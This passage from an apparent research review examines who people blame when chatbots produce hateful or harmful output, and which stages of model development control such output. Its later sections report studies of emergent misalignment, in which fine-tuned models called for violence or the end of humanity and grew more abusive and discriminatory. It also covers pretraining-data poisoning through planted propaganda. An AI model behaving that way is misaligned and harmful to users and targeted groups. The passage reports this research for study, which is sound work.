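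People may have been judging the company's own decision, without moving blame from one party to another. Putting a machine with no concept of human health in charge of fertiliser is a worse choice than using a better-equipped one. Likewise, a company that released a chatbot that could not recognise a slur would deserve more blame for carelessness, whatever people thought of the chatbot.

In a companion experiment with 513 participants, reported in *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021), Jarvis was a human employee, a subcontracting company or a robot, and either knew or did not know that the fertiliser pollutes groundwater. Knowledge had by far the largest effect on blame (0.219), while the type of agent had a small one (0.038). People also seemed to mean it literally when they said that the robot knew. They could also say that it "knew", in quotation marks, or that it just had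 the information, but they did not switch to these weaker descriptions.

Oddly, people blamed the robot less when residents fell ill than when heavy rain happened to prevent the harm. Stuart and Kneer suggest that once someone has been hurt, people sense a danger of letting the responsible humans escape blame. But they asked only about the robot, Jarvis, and not about the company that used it, so they couldn't check whether people blamed the humans more instead. The effect also looks fragile, since it was barely significant when the robot knew of the pollution and not significant when it didn't. In Kneer and Stuart's experiment, whether anyone fell ill made no significant difference to the robot's blame.

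A current chatbot can explain what a slur means and why it hurts, so people may see it as closer to the capable Jarvis than to the simple one. If so, they would blame it more than they would blame a cruder program for the same words. Neither experiment gives much reason to expect them to blame its developer correspondingly less.

### What an explanation reveals

The three experiments in *Blaming Humans and Machines* varied the reason an AI system gave for a decision. In the first, with 209 participants, a technology firm's AI rejects a job applicant named Taylor. The rejection email either gives no explanation, says she lacks experience, or says the AI decided this "because you are a woman". In the other two, with 406 and 538 participants, a hospital's AI classifies Taylor as a non-critical patient. The AI either gives no reason, cites her lack of existing conditions, or cites her sex. In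 some versions of the third experiment, Taylor is African American and the AI cites her race.

Participants rated each party's blame separately, on a scale from 0 to 6. The researchers call the firm and the hospital "users" of the AI, but both are deployers because they chose to apply the system to members of the public. The arrows run from no explanation to a discriminatory explanation.

| Party | Job application | Hospital, first experiment | Hospital, second experiment |
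|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3.25 → 3.18 | 3.62 → 3.71 | 3.05 → 3.17 |
| Developer | 3.51 → 5.25 | 4.27 → 4.96 | 3.88 → 4.88 |
| Deployer | 3.91 → 5.07 | 4.74 → 5.06 | 4.65 → 4.93 |

The explanation increased blame on the developer every time, with a large effect for the job application (partial eta squared 0.17) and medium effects at the hospital (0.06 and 0.07). Blame on the firm also rose clearly, but the smaller rises for the hospital could be due to chance. An innocent explanation made no reliable difference to anyone's blame, so a company can't expect to be blamed less merely because its system gives reasons.

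The outcome also affected blame. In the hospital experiments, Taylor either received medication after eight hours or died waiting. A death raised the hospital's blame by about 0.8 points, the developer's by about 0.5, and the AI's by 0.6 in one experiment and 0.8 in the other. The paper's summary that harm has "little to no effect" on blame for the machine is therefore too strong. The AI's blame rose by almost as many points as the hospital's, but people disagreed more about the AI, so the same rise is a smaller statistical effect.

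The researchers suggest that people may blame each party for what it controls. A developer shapes how a system reaches its decisions, while a hospital decides whether to use it and on whom. If people judge chatbots in the same way, they would blame mainly the developer for the bigotry in a reply. The deployer would get more of the blame for the damage the reply did, for instance if a school had given the chatbot to children.

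The second hospital experiment also came close to testing the excuse that a system learned its behaviour from data. Some participants read that the AI had learned from past decisions "without explicit rules set by those involved in its development". Reading this did not significantly change how much they blamed the AI, the developer or the hospital. The researchers regard the manipulation as a failure, because it barely changed how much control people thought the developer had. But a company that blamed its training data would need to convince people that the developer had less control, and one short passage did not do so.

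Participants' written reasons give some evidence on whether people use the AI as a scapegoat for the developer. Those who justified blaming the AI by its part in the decision, or who simply said that it was to blame, blamed it about 1.8 points more than others did, and blamed the developer about 0.3 points more. Scapegoating would have lowered the developer's blame, and the researchers conclude that blaming the AI did not shift blame away from the developer. But participants who stressed that people had programmed the AI blamed it about 1 point less and the developer about 0.5 points more, which looks like a trade-off.

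Both patterns come from comparing different people. Someone who is angry about the decision may blame everyone, while someone who thinks of software as a tool may blame its maker instead. Neither pattern shows how a person's blame of the developer changes when that same person comes to blame the AI more.

### What the person using the AI did

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, tested whether using AI changes how much credit or blame a person gets for what they publish. The 1,802 participants were from the United Kingdom, the United States, China and Singapore. They read about Robin, who writes a blog post without AI, with a standard language model, or with one trained further on Robin's own writing, then skims the post and puts it online. The post turns out to be full of either useful information or harmful disinformation. Participants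 rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 ("none at all") to 100 ("all of it").

Using a standard language model did not significantly reduce the blame Robin received. In the United States and China, blame was not significantly different from when Robin wrote without AI. In the United Kingdom, people blamed Robin 11 points more for using the standard model, a medium-to-large difference (0.67 standard deviations). A programming error spoiled the comparison in Singapore. The personalised model made little difference to blame. Chinese participants blamed Robin about 5 points more for using it than for using the standard one, but this difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for participants' experience with AI and attitudes to technology.

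The results differed for credit, which fell by 12 to 25 points when Robin used a standard language model for a useful post. People apparently think someone must put in effort to deserve credit but can be blamed just for being careless. One American participant wrote, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility."

The label "all of it" presents blame as something to be shared, so participants could easily have lowered Robin's rating to give some of the blame to the AI. That makes it significant that the ratings did not fall. The experiment didn't include a question about the AI's developer, so it can't show whether Robin's carelessness reduced the blame on the company. Robin is also in a similar position to someone who posts a chatbot's slur without reading it, so the results provide little evidence about cases where a chatbot insults a customer without provocation.

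Employees who work alongside an AI are a different kind of user. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,801 participants in total. In each, a team of two processes loans at a bank, and an investigation finds the team responsible for an error. The scenario never specifies which teammate caused it. Participants split responsibility between the two on sliders from 0 to 100. The table gives the share of responsibility assigned to the human whose teammate varied. That human was either the participant or another employee.

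| Experiment | Error | Share with a human teammate | Share with an AI teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, participant in the team | Discriminatory lending | 41 | 48 |
| 2, another employee | Falsified client information | 51 | 65 |
| 2, another employee | Wrong file numbers | 54 | 65 |
| 3, participant in the team | Loans too large to repay | 48 | 59 |
| 4, participant in the team | Discriminatory lending | 45 | 56 |
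| 4, another employee | Discriminatory lending | 55 | 64 |

People always assigned the human more responsibility when the teammate was an AI, by between 0.24 and 0.71 standard deviations. They did so even when they imagined themselves on the team and had a reason to shift responsibility to the AI. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to perceived autonomy, meaning how free a teammate seems to make its own choices. In the second experiment, differences in perceived autonomy statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect. In the fourth, the extent to which people saw the teammate as having a mind did not account for it. The researchers did not preregister the experiments, meaning they did not publicly commit to an analysis in advance.

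The AI still received between a third and a half of the responsibility, compared with 7.8% in Joo's first study. This is likely because the two-ended slider had no option for the bank or the company that built the AI, so participants who suspected a badly trained model could only move the slider towards the AI. The human employee's share might also have been much smaller if the bank had been an option. These experiments show that people don't readily excuse an employee because their partner is a machine, but they can't show whether the developer receives less blame as a result.

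Nyilasy and colleagues treat the reaction to Grok's extremist posts in 2025 as an example of people blaming AI. But the outrage they describe was directed at xAI, Grok's developer, the kind of party they left off their slider.

### When a human and a machine are both at fault

The bank result can be reconciled with the finding by Shank and colleagues that people blamed a human less for monitoring an AI than for deciding alone. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI partner with a human partner, whereas Shank and colleagues compared an AI partner with no partner. Suppose observers give an employee 100 points of blame for writing a hateful post alone, 60 for letting an AI's post through, and 50 for letting a colleague's post through. Both findings would then hold, because the employee's blame falls when anyone else shares the work but falls less when the other party is a machine.

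The experiment by Shank and colleagues is also one of the few that included hateful content. According to Stuart and Kneer, one of its scenarios featured a bot that tweeted hate speech. People faulted the AI less than the human and considered the AI's conduct more permissible, both when a human monitored the AI and when the AI advised a human. However, this result combines all four scenarios, so people may have judged the hateful bot differently from the rest.

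Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, studied cases in which a human and a machine act independently and both contribute to a harm, rather than cases in which the human supervises or uses the machine. Across three studies, 628 participants read scenarios about automated driving, medicine or military decisions in which each party either followed or broke a norm. In the first two studies, people blamed a party more if it had broken a norm, and the effect did not differ between machines and humans. In the third, blame for one party reduced blame for the other, whether the blamed party was the human or the machine.

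This compensatory pattern is the most direct evidence that blame can move. Applied to a chatbot, it suggests that people would blame the chatbot less if they learned that a user had spent an hour coaxing it into using a slur, and would blame the user less if the chatbot had started the abuse. It is much weaker evidence about blame for the company, because the company made the chatbot or chose to release it, rather than acting alongside it as one driver acts alongside another.

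Perhaps blaming one party more leads people to blame another less when the two act side by side, but not when one is a machine and the other answers for it. Someone can think worse of a vicious dog without thinking better of its owner. This would explain why the participants in *Blaming Humans and Machines* who blamed the AI also blamed its developer slightly more. It would also fit the experiment by Qiao and colleagues, in which an uncaring chatbot didn't seem to reduce the blame on its company's founder. The main evidence against it comes from Kneer and Stuart's farm scenario, where the company's blame fell only slightly. An experiment could test the idea directly by having people separately rate how much they blame a user who coaxes a chatbot into producing hateful content, the chatbot, and its developer.

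### From farms, banks and hospitals to speech

Several of these effects have appeared more than once, but only in work by the teams that first reported them. A discriminatory explanation raised the developer's blame in three experiments and two settings. Humans received a larger share of the blame alongside an AI teammate in four experiments, all set in a bank. Writing with a standard language model did not significantly reduce the user's blame in any of three countries. The compensatory pattern comes from one study. The finding that human-like wording doesn't matter comes from one large experiment, but Hou and colleagues cite two earlier studies, by Inie and colleagues and by Dorsch and Deroy, in which wording had no overall effect on how people judged AI products.

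Few of the experiments concern speech. The evidence for the compensatory pattern comes from experiments on driving, medicine and military decisions, and two of the three experiments on explanations used a fictional hospital. The cases closest to a hateful chatbot are Robin's disinformation, the hateful Twitter bot, and some of those in Hou and colleagues' survey.

The finding about Robin should apply best to hateful content, because publishing a chatbot's slur without checking it is much the same act as publishing its disinformation. The effect of a discriminatory explanation is harder to transfer. Rejecting a job application can be proper, so the explanation shows what was wrong, whereas a slur is recognizably wrong without one. People may therefore blame the developer heavily from the start, so further information could raise the rating less. However, "because you are a woman" is itself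 a demeaning sentence from a machine, and people mostly blamed the humans behind the system for it.

The results from driving and medicine may apply least well when a user has provoked the chatbot. A patient in an emergency room does nothing to make the AI discriminate, and a careless driver seldom wants a crash, but a user who coaxes a chatbot into a slur wants that outcome. The path model predicts heavy blame for such a user, but it doesn't show whether the developer is blamed less as a result, since the developer could have foreseen that some users would try. The four-country experiment can't answer this either, because Robin was only careless. The mock-juror study by Nguyen and colleagues addresses the question more directly, because jurors had to divide fault among a deployer, a user and an AI.

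## What polls, social media posts and interviews show

In most of the experiments so far, researchers wrote the scenario and chose which parties people could blame. Pollsters also choose the parties, but they question many more people and usually try to make their sample match a country's population. People can name parties more freely in social media posts and interviews. The results seem to disagree. Poll respondents mostly hold companies responsible, while Twitter users mention the algorithm more often than any other party. None of this research directly covers blame for a hateful chatbot reply. The closest harms it covers are false political content, sexist career advice and biased decisions.

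### Polls that ask who is most to blame

In 2024, after an airline's chatbot had wrongly promised a passenger a discount, YouGov asked more than 18,000 people in 17 markets who should be most to blame when AI chatbots give inaccurate information. Most (54%) chose the company using the chatbot, while 26% chose the chatbot's developer. Only 3% chose the customers, and another 3% said no one was to blame. YouGov doesn't break down the remaining 14%, which probably includes people who didn't know.

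People blamed the deployer about twice as often as the developer. That makes sense when an airline's chatbot gives a wrong answer about a discount, because the airline knows its own prices and the developer doesn't. The pattern may not hold when a chatbot produces a slur. In the job application experiment in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, a discriminatory explanation raised blame on the developer more than on the firm that used the system.

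YouGov also asked whether companies should generally be responsible for incorrect information from their chatbots, and 71% said yes. If the same people answered both questions, at least 17% of them held the company responsible without naming it as the party most to blame, which a question that allows only one answer would not show.

The same survey included a rough test of whether people blame a company less when a chatbot makes the mistake. Across all markets, 76% would hold a company responsible for errors by its customer service staff, 79% for errors on its website and 71% for errors by its chatbot. In the United States the figures were 76%, 79% and 74%. A few people do seem to excuse a company when the mistake is a chatbot's.

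The share of people who held companies responsible for errors varied much more between countries than between chatbots and websites. In Great Britain 81% held companies responsible for their chatbots' errors, but in France only 57% did. Most of this gap has little to do with AI, because the French were also less likely to hold companies responsible for errors on their websites (67%, compared with 88% of the British). The share was lower for chatbots than for websites by 10 points in France and 7 in Great Britain.

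Verasight's *Few Americans think platforms are responsible for AI content* (2026) covers political content, which is closer to hateful content. In March 2026 the polling firm asked 1,000 US adults, "Who bears the most responsibility for harmful political content generated by AI systems?" Respondents ranked four parties, and 12% put "the platform where the content was posted" first, 32% second, 34% third and 21% last.

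The title claims more than the data support. About 45% of respondents put the platform first or second, only a little below the 50% that random ordering would produce. Someone can also rank a party third and still think it badly at fault, as with the rankings that Hou and colleagues collected. Verasight reports only the platform's result, so readers can tell that 88% put another party first but not which one. The result is also hard to apply to Grok, because xAI owned both the platform and the chatbot.

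### Polls about free speech, guardrails and liability

Other poll questions concern what the rules should be. In the same survey, reported in Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), respondents said whether they agreed that an AI system that generates false and harmful political content should count as "an autonomous speaker under freedom of speech principles" and not as "a tool used by humans". Some 45% disagreed, including 27% who disagreed strongly, while 23% agreed and 31% neither agreed nor disagreed.

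Respondents who disagreed may not have been refusing to blame the machine, because the statement combines two ideas. Free speech principles usually protect a speaker, so someone who thinks the AI is at fault could disagree in order to deny it that protection. Respondents who disagreed because they see AI as a tool presumably hold people responsible, perhaps the person who used the tool or the company that made it.

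Britons agree much more about whether AI companies should prevent hateful content at all. In January 2026, during a row over people using Grok to "undress" women and children in photos, YouGov asked the British public about existing guardrails on AI tools. Between 92% and 97% supported guardrails against each of several kinds of output, including sexual images of children, instructions for making weapons, and hate speech. YouGov gives no separate figure for hate speech.

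In the path model, this poll result is evidence about obligation. If nearly everyone thinks AI tools should have such guardrails, a company can't easily argue that preventing slurs was not its job. The poll doesn't show how people would divide blame when a guardrail fails or a user deliberately gets around one. Opinions of Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, don't show this either. In the same survey 73% viewed him unfavourably, much as in the previous September, but people can blame an owner for an incident without changing an opinion that was already low.

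Two American advocacy groups have commissioned polls on liability. One is Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safeguards. For ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), the polling firm Morning Consult asked 2,076 registered voters whether "the company that created the chatbot" should be held accountable if a chatbot encourages a user to hurt themselves or someone else and the harm then happens. Of those voters, 68% agreed strongly, 19% agreed somewhat and 7% disagreed.

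That 87% is probably a high estimate. The question named no other party, so respondents couldn't say that the user or the deployer was more at fault. They had also just answered three questions about romantic and erotic chatbots, one of them about children under 16, which may have made them judge more harshly. The question was also about physical harm. A hateful reply may cause none, so people could be less willing to hold the company accountable for it.

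The second group, Demand Progress, asked people to choose between two positions in its *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025). In the survey, 59% thought that people harmed by "misleading, illegal, or otherwise faulty recommendations" from AI should be able to hold "AI developers and/or deployers" liable for damages. Another 20% wanted Congress to protect AI companies from liability for unintended harm, and 21% were unsure.

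The wording favoured the sponsor's side, because the option to protect companies gave "helping someone build or use a biological or chemical weapon" as an example of such harm, and few people would want to excuse that. Support for liability was still far below ARI's 87%. Much of the difference is probably because this poll offered an alternative and an easy way to be unsure, although the harms differed too. Because of the phrase "and/or", the result also doesn't show which of the two kinds of company people would hold responsible, whereas YouGov's respondents had to choose between them.

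These polls rarely list governments among the parties people can blame. Joo's participants, who had that option, assigned the government some of the responsibility. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey from June and July 2026, 68% of US adults thought the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% thought it had done too much.

### What people post without being asked

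To find out whom people blame when nobody gives them a list, Franklin and colleagues collected 23,789 tweets from the month after each of several well-known incidents. The incidents involving AI were:

- an algorithm that predicted British students' exam grades
- COMPAS, which estimates whether a defendant will reoffend
- a self-driving Uber that killed someone
- a crash by a self-driving Tesla
- an Amazon hiring algorithm that was biased against women
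- the use of AI to generate art and text

For comparison, the researchers added road accidents with human drivers and scandals over university admissions. Five coders read a sample of 1,342 tweets and found 563 that attributed responsibility to someone or something. They then recorded who or what that was in each case.

| Party or thing | Attributions | Share of the 563 tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 180 | 32% |
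| Government | 79 | 14% |
| Company | 75 | 13% |
| The wider system | 72 | 13% |
| Someone else discussing the incident | 52 | 9% |
| Developer | 44 | 8% |
| User | 36 | 6% |
| News media | 17 | 3% |
| Training data | 6 | 1% |
| Victim | 6 | 1% |

Some of the 180 attributions were neutral, and others praised an algorithm for its art or writing. When Franklin and colleagues counted only blame, the algorithm still led with 28%, more than twice the share of companies (13%) or governments (12%). Its share was probably higher among tweets about AI, because the total also includes comparison cases, such as accidents, in which no algorithm was involved.

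The choice of categories also affects the result, because the algorithm is one category while the humans behind it are split into several. Companies, developers, governments and users together received 234 attributions, compared with 180 for the algorithm. A researcher using only two categories, "the AI" and "the people responsible for it", would have reported that Twitter users mostly point to people.

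Whom people named also depended on their complaint. The researchers used clustering to sort the tweets into six groups. In the group that complained about a bad result, 69% of tweets concerned the algorithm and 25% the government. In the group that complained about bias, 26% concerned the algorithm, 18% the wider system and 27% someone else discussing the incident, perhaps because people were accusing each other of prejudice. A hateful reply is more like bias than a wrong grade, so the algorithm might not dominate tweets about it. Online reactions to Tay and Grok are better evidence of whom people blame for hateful replies.

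Very few tweets followed the steps of the path model. Only five mentioned whether anyone had intended or foreseen the harm, and 39 mentioned an obligation. Far more discussed bias (118) or how capable someone or something was (110). This may be because tweets are short, and people who have views about a company's intentions may not have room to include them. Tweets are therefore better evidence of whom people name than of why they name them.

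People also blamed companies for being too strict. Franklin and colleagues found that people who blamed AI companies often accused them of using AI to censor certain users. The same complaint was common in the 2,078 Reddit posts analysed in *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, a study of Character.AI, where people design characters for others to chat with. Some users objected to characters that turned a conversation sexual without warning, but far more objected to filters that cut sexual scenes short. One user called the filtering inconsistent because the characters still "say things that are degrading to people based on gender or ability".

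That remark is one of the few in this research about demeaning chatbot text that someone had actually encountered. The person who made it implicitly blames the platform for choosing to filter sex more strictly than insults. The remark also complicates the British poll's findings, because people who support guardrails in general can still be annoyed by the ones they encounter. A company can therefore expect some blame whichever way it adjusts its filters.

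On Character.AI, people can also blame a character's creator, whom few polls or experiments include. The creator writes the character's name, greeting and often a longer description, and the platform's language model generates what the character says. Some users blamed inexperienced creators for bad conversations. Some creators accepted this and took their characters offline to rework them. Others put a disclaimer in the greeting to signal that they didn't fully control what the character might say. Other posters suspected the user, and one asked what the user had done to make the character "act like that". The researchers found no consensus and didn't count the answers, so the posts don't show which view was most common.

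A few posts did explain the characters' behavior by the data they had learned from. One user guessed that fan fiction with scenes of doubtful consent had taught the characters to escalate. Two others, discussing an unusual sexual interest that had come up, suspected that the characters learn from conversations with other users, and one of them thought this made it worse. Their explanation still left people to blame, namely those other users.

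### What people answer when someone asks for reasons

For *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 people aged 18 to 29 about manipulative chatbot replies. Each participant read eleven scenarios drawn from real incidents. In one, a chatbot praises a user for giving up medication. In another, it slips product links into advice about lighting. If participants saw a reply as manipulative, the interviewer asked who was responsible and suggested the model, the company or its developers, and the user as possible answers.

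The answers changed with the scenario. When a chatbot posed as an expert, 22 participants held the company responsible, eight the model and two the user, while two blamed nobody. When a chatbot gave a confident answer whose reasoning was hidden or invented, 13 held the model responsible, 11 the company and two the user. When a chatbot flattered a user about their IQ, six held the user responsible, and one explained that such users "just blindly trust" the chatbot.

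Participants who blamed the company often suspected that it had designed the behaviour for its own benefit, while those who blamed the model tended to describe the behaviour as part of how it works. This fits the path model. People might blame the model more often for a hateful reply, since most companies gain nothing from one and it would probably look more like a malfunction than a sales trick. This wouldn't protect a company from blame if it had advertised its chatbot as offensive or uncensored.

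The counts have some limitations. The participants were young, and many studied computing or design. The interviewers' list combined the developer and the deployer. One participant who thought "the model itself might have bias" was counted as blaming the model, although Shi and colleagues say the remark may have been about flaws in the training data. Blame for the data can therefore be counted as blame for the model, just as it can be included in Joo's category of "programmer".

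Some participants gave answers that would not fit a list of set options. One thought that the company and the model were both responsible but that a disclaimer put the company in "a grey area". Another said, "I don't know who to blame", and added that it just felt wrong. Several thought users could do little. One said that users can't change the model, so their only choice was to stop using it.

In *Who's Sorry Now*, 162 people recruited online judged how a chatbot apologised for three mistakes. One mistake was sexist. When a user named Alice says she enjoys solving problems and working in teams, the chatbot suggests nursing or teaching, and she asks whether it would have given a boy the same advice.

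Participants also rated how much control chatbots have over their actions and how responsible chatbots are for them. The average was only 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 7. When they explained their ratings, 39% wrote that a chatbot is just code that can't act for itself, 31% pointed to the humans who create, control or use it ("The humans behind the AI are responsible," one wrote), and 30% called it a machine without consciousness.

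When asked about the sexist reply itself, 40% of participants described it as a minor error and 19% as a major one. About 12% attributed it to the programming, 10% to the user and 9% to the training data. That last figure is much higher than the 1% on Twitter, but one of the apologies, which participants had probably read before commenting, mentioned stereotypes in the chatbot's "training set".

Participants' reactions to that apology are the best evidence on how people receive the excuse. They preferred an apology that explained the mistake to one that expressed sympathy for a mix-up over time zones, but they preferred sympathy for the sexist advice. For that advice, the explanation did not do significantly better than a bare "I'm sorry" followed by better advice. Some participants thought the explanation deflected blame onto the training data. But it also repeated the insult by referring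 to the chatbot's "biased assumption that a woman would be interested in teaching", and participants may have disliked hearing the stereotype again as much as they disliked the excuse.

### Why lists favour the company and tweets favour the algorithm

Poll results differ from tweets partly because of the answer options in the polls. YouGov reports no answer for the chatbot itself, and ARI asked only about the company, so neither poll could have found that people blame the chatbot. But the options can't be the whole explanation, because Joo's participants could choose the AI and still gave it very little of the responsibility.

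Of the four kinds of responsibility, tweets probably also contain more judgements of cause, and polls more judgements of blame or liability. A pollster who asks who "should be held accountable" is asking for someone who can apologise, pay or change something, and a chatbot is a poor candidate. Someone who tweets that an algorithm ruined their exam results is naming the cause they can see, and may never have considered who should answer for it. They may also be using "the algorithm" as shorthand for the exam authority that chose it. A coder who has only the tweet can't ask what they meant, and has to record an attribution to the algorithm.

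The apology study supports this explanation, because it combined free text with a direct question about responsibility. Few participants blamed the machine, but many would have if free text alone led people to do so. The question seems to matter more than whether people can answer in their own words.

The incidents could still account for some of the difference. YouGov's respondents pictured a company that had given its customers a chatbot, so they immediately had a responsible party in mind, while people tweeting about AI art had no such company to think of. The two groups of people also differ. Verasight (2026), for instance, weighted its answers to match US adults on age, race, income, region and past vote, among other things. Nobody can weight tweets this way, and they come only from people who cared enough to post.

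The polls suggest that many people who complain about "the bot" after a hateful reply would name a company if asked who should answer for what it wrote. But the company is likely to see the posts long before anyone runs a poll. If most of them complain about "the bot", managers may mistakenly conclude that the public holds the bot responsible and expects little from the company.

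## Where control over hateful output lies

People who blame a company for its chatbot's hateful reply usually assume the company could have prevented it. Researchers can test that assumption by changing one stage of how replies are produced, keeping the others fixed, and measuring how much harmful text results. They rarely measure hateful content alone. Many use toxicity, a score for rude or abusive text of any kind, and others count several kinds of harmful reply together.

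### The path of a hateful sentence

The insult that the online shop's chatbot sent to its customer depended on decisions at six stages:

1. Data selection: the developer chooses which text to collect and what to filter out.
2. First training: the developer trains the language model on that text, so the model learns to continue hateful sentences as well as harmless ones.
3. Post-training: the developer decides which requests the model should refuse. The deployer or another company may then add fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of its own examples.
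4. System prompt and retrieved text: the deployer writes the prompt and may connect the chatbot to documents, such as product reviews, from which software copies passages into the model's input.
5. The request: the user decides what to ask.
6. Output filter: the developer or the deployer can run a separate program that checks messages and blocks some of them.

*Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) notes that the system prompt normally takes precedence over the user's request. Deployers also alter their prompts and document collections after release, as Chaturvedi and colleagues point out, so replies can change while the language model stays the same.

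### Toxic text in the training data

Large collections of web text contain a lot of hateful content. *LLM Harms* (Chen, Atkinson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of earlier research, mentions studies that found slurs in such collections and also in the text that models generated. The obvious remedy is to filter out the slurs before training.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how toxic training data affects a model's output. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open language model, on the same amount of filtered web text, plus enough posts from the anonymous forum 4chan to make up between 0% and 25% of the data. Each version then continued 3,000 openings from ToxiGen, a dataset about 13 demographic groups, including ethnic minorities, sexual minorities and disabled people. An automatic rater scored the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 100.

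The researchers also tried several ways of making the models less toxic after initial training. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to copy example answers, preference training teaches it to favour the better of two answers, and steering changes its internal activity while it writes.

| Treatment after the first training | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
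| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without treatment, the 4chan text made the model 8.1 points more toxic. After every treatment, however, the model trained on 4chan was less toxic than the one trained without it. Li and colleagues think a model needs enough toxic text in its training data to form a distinct internal representation of toxicity, which later training can suppress without disturbing much else. In support of this, they found that simple classifiers detected toxic text more accurately from the internal activity of the model trained on 4chan than from that of the other model.

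With steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% 4chan text and rose again beyond that. The strong steering that produced the score of 2.6 also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Olmo-1B is much smaller than commercial models, and the best amount of toxic text for a large model could be quite different.

Other research suggests that filtering training data works poorly against toxicity. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that removing text about biological threats gave a model lasting protection, but notes that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to attack after safety training than unfiltered ones. This may be because an insult, unlike a biological weapon, requires no rare knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites earlier findings that models trained on less toxic text are worse at recognising it.

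A company that blames hateful output on its training data is giving an incomplete explanation, because it also controls the preference training that can follow. In Li and colleagues' experiment, models trained on the same 4chan posts scored 49.5 or 27.5 depending on whether they then went through preference training.

People who write public text also have some control, at least if they set out to influence a model. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) measured the effect of text planted in public discussions to favour one of two entities. When planted text made up 0.1% of the training data, the smallest model preferred the favoured entity 73.9% of the time, compared with 55.3% without it. After supervised fine-tuning, this 18.6-point gap shrank to 7.4 points. The larger models kept less than 15% of the original effect. This suggests that the developer's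 later training strongly affects how much influence outsiders retain, although the study measured a preference between two entities, not hatred. Someone who once posted a bigoted joke would have far less influence than an organised campaign.

Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro argue in a report by Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) that the large commercial models probably learned from similar text, so differences in what the models will write must come largely from the companies' design choices. Their evidence concerns political opinions. The similarity of the training text is an assumption, because companies publish little about their training data.

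### What later training can break

Even a small proportion of bad examples can do harm at this stage. *DATE-LM* (2025) compared models trained only on harmless examples with models also trained on a small proportion of unsafe ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the unsafe examples raised the rate of toxic replies from 32.0% to 40.7%. For two smaller models, the rate rose by about five and six percentage points.

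Less obviously, examples with no hateful content could have a similar effect. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on computer code with security flaws. When asked about other subjects, the model sometimes suggested violence as a way to make money or called for the end of humanity. They named this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on a narrow task had made the model behave badly in general. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) gives the rate of bad answers as 20% on eight questions that Betley's team had picked for their interesting results, and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

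In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured abusive content and discrimination separately, so their work is especially relevant to hateful replies. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment and compared each model with its version before fine-tuning. They excluded test questions on the subject of the fine-tuning. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers. The controls hardly changed, so the bad answers, rather than fine-tuning itself, must have caused most of the effect.

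The score is the change in the rate of bad replies after fine-tuning, divided by the largest increase possible. If *r* is the rate before fine-tuning and *r′* the rate afterwards, the score is (*r′* − *r*) / (1 − *r*). A model that went from 10% to 55% abusive replies would score 0.45 / 0.90 = 0.5.

Averaged over the datasets, Ministral-3-14B scored 0.64 for abusive content and 0.70 for discrimination, and Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.31 and 0.33. Gemma-4-31B scored 0.05 and 0.01, and Qwen3.8-27B did not change. Some of these differences may have other causes. Ministral also became less capable and less coherent, and the fine-tuning method may have reached too little of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture to affect it. Each model was trained only once on each dataset.

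Whether a company could have foreseen such a change depends partly on when it did the fine-tuning. Before 2025, hardly anyone would have expected training on insecure code to make a chatbot more bigoted. The risk is now well known, but its size in a particular case is still hard to predict. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models after training on insecure code. They found that larger models were more vulnerable, but Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size. According to *DataShield* (2026), even fine-tuning on an ordinary, harmless set of instructions severely weakened the safety of Qwen2.5, though it had no obvious effect on Llama3.

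A company can test its model after fine-tuning, but a short test may miss the problem. In Domingues and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning on insecure code changed the average discrimination score by 0.18, although the eight questions from the original research detected no misalignment.

Developers can prevent much of this misalignment while keeping most of what the model learns from training. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training and looked for the last one that had not become misaligned. In five of the seven cases where training on insecure code caused misalignment, that copy had already learned at least 90% of the task. They could not save copies of GPT-4o, so they made it learn in smaller steps, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

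Misalignment was harder to prevent when models were trained on reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, and stopping training early never prevented this without losing more than a tenth of task performance. However, many test questions concerned harm and safety, so the models may partly have been repeating what they had learned.

A model that starts out well behaved can still become misaligned when someone fine-tunes it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models pretrained on text that taught them different things about AI behaviour. Some were better behaved at first, but all four became misaligned after each of three narrow fine-tunes. Later repairs may also be incomplete. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning on risky financial advice raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate of misaligned answers from 0%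 to 40.7%, and steering lowered it only to 21–24%. A developer that released a safe model may therefore have little control over how it behaves after another company fine-tunes it.

### What instructions can change

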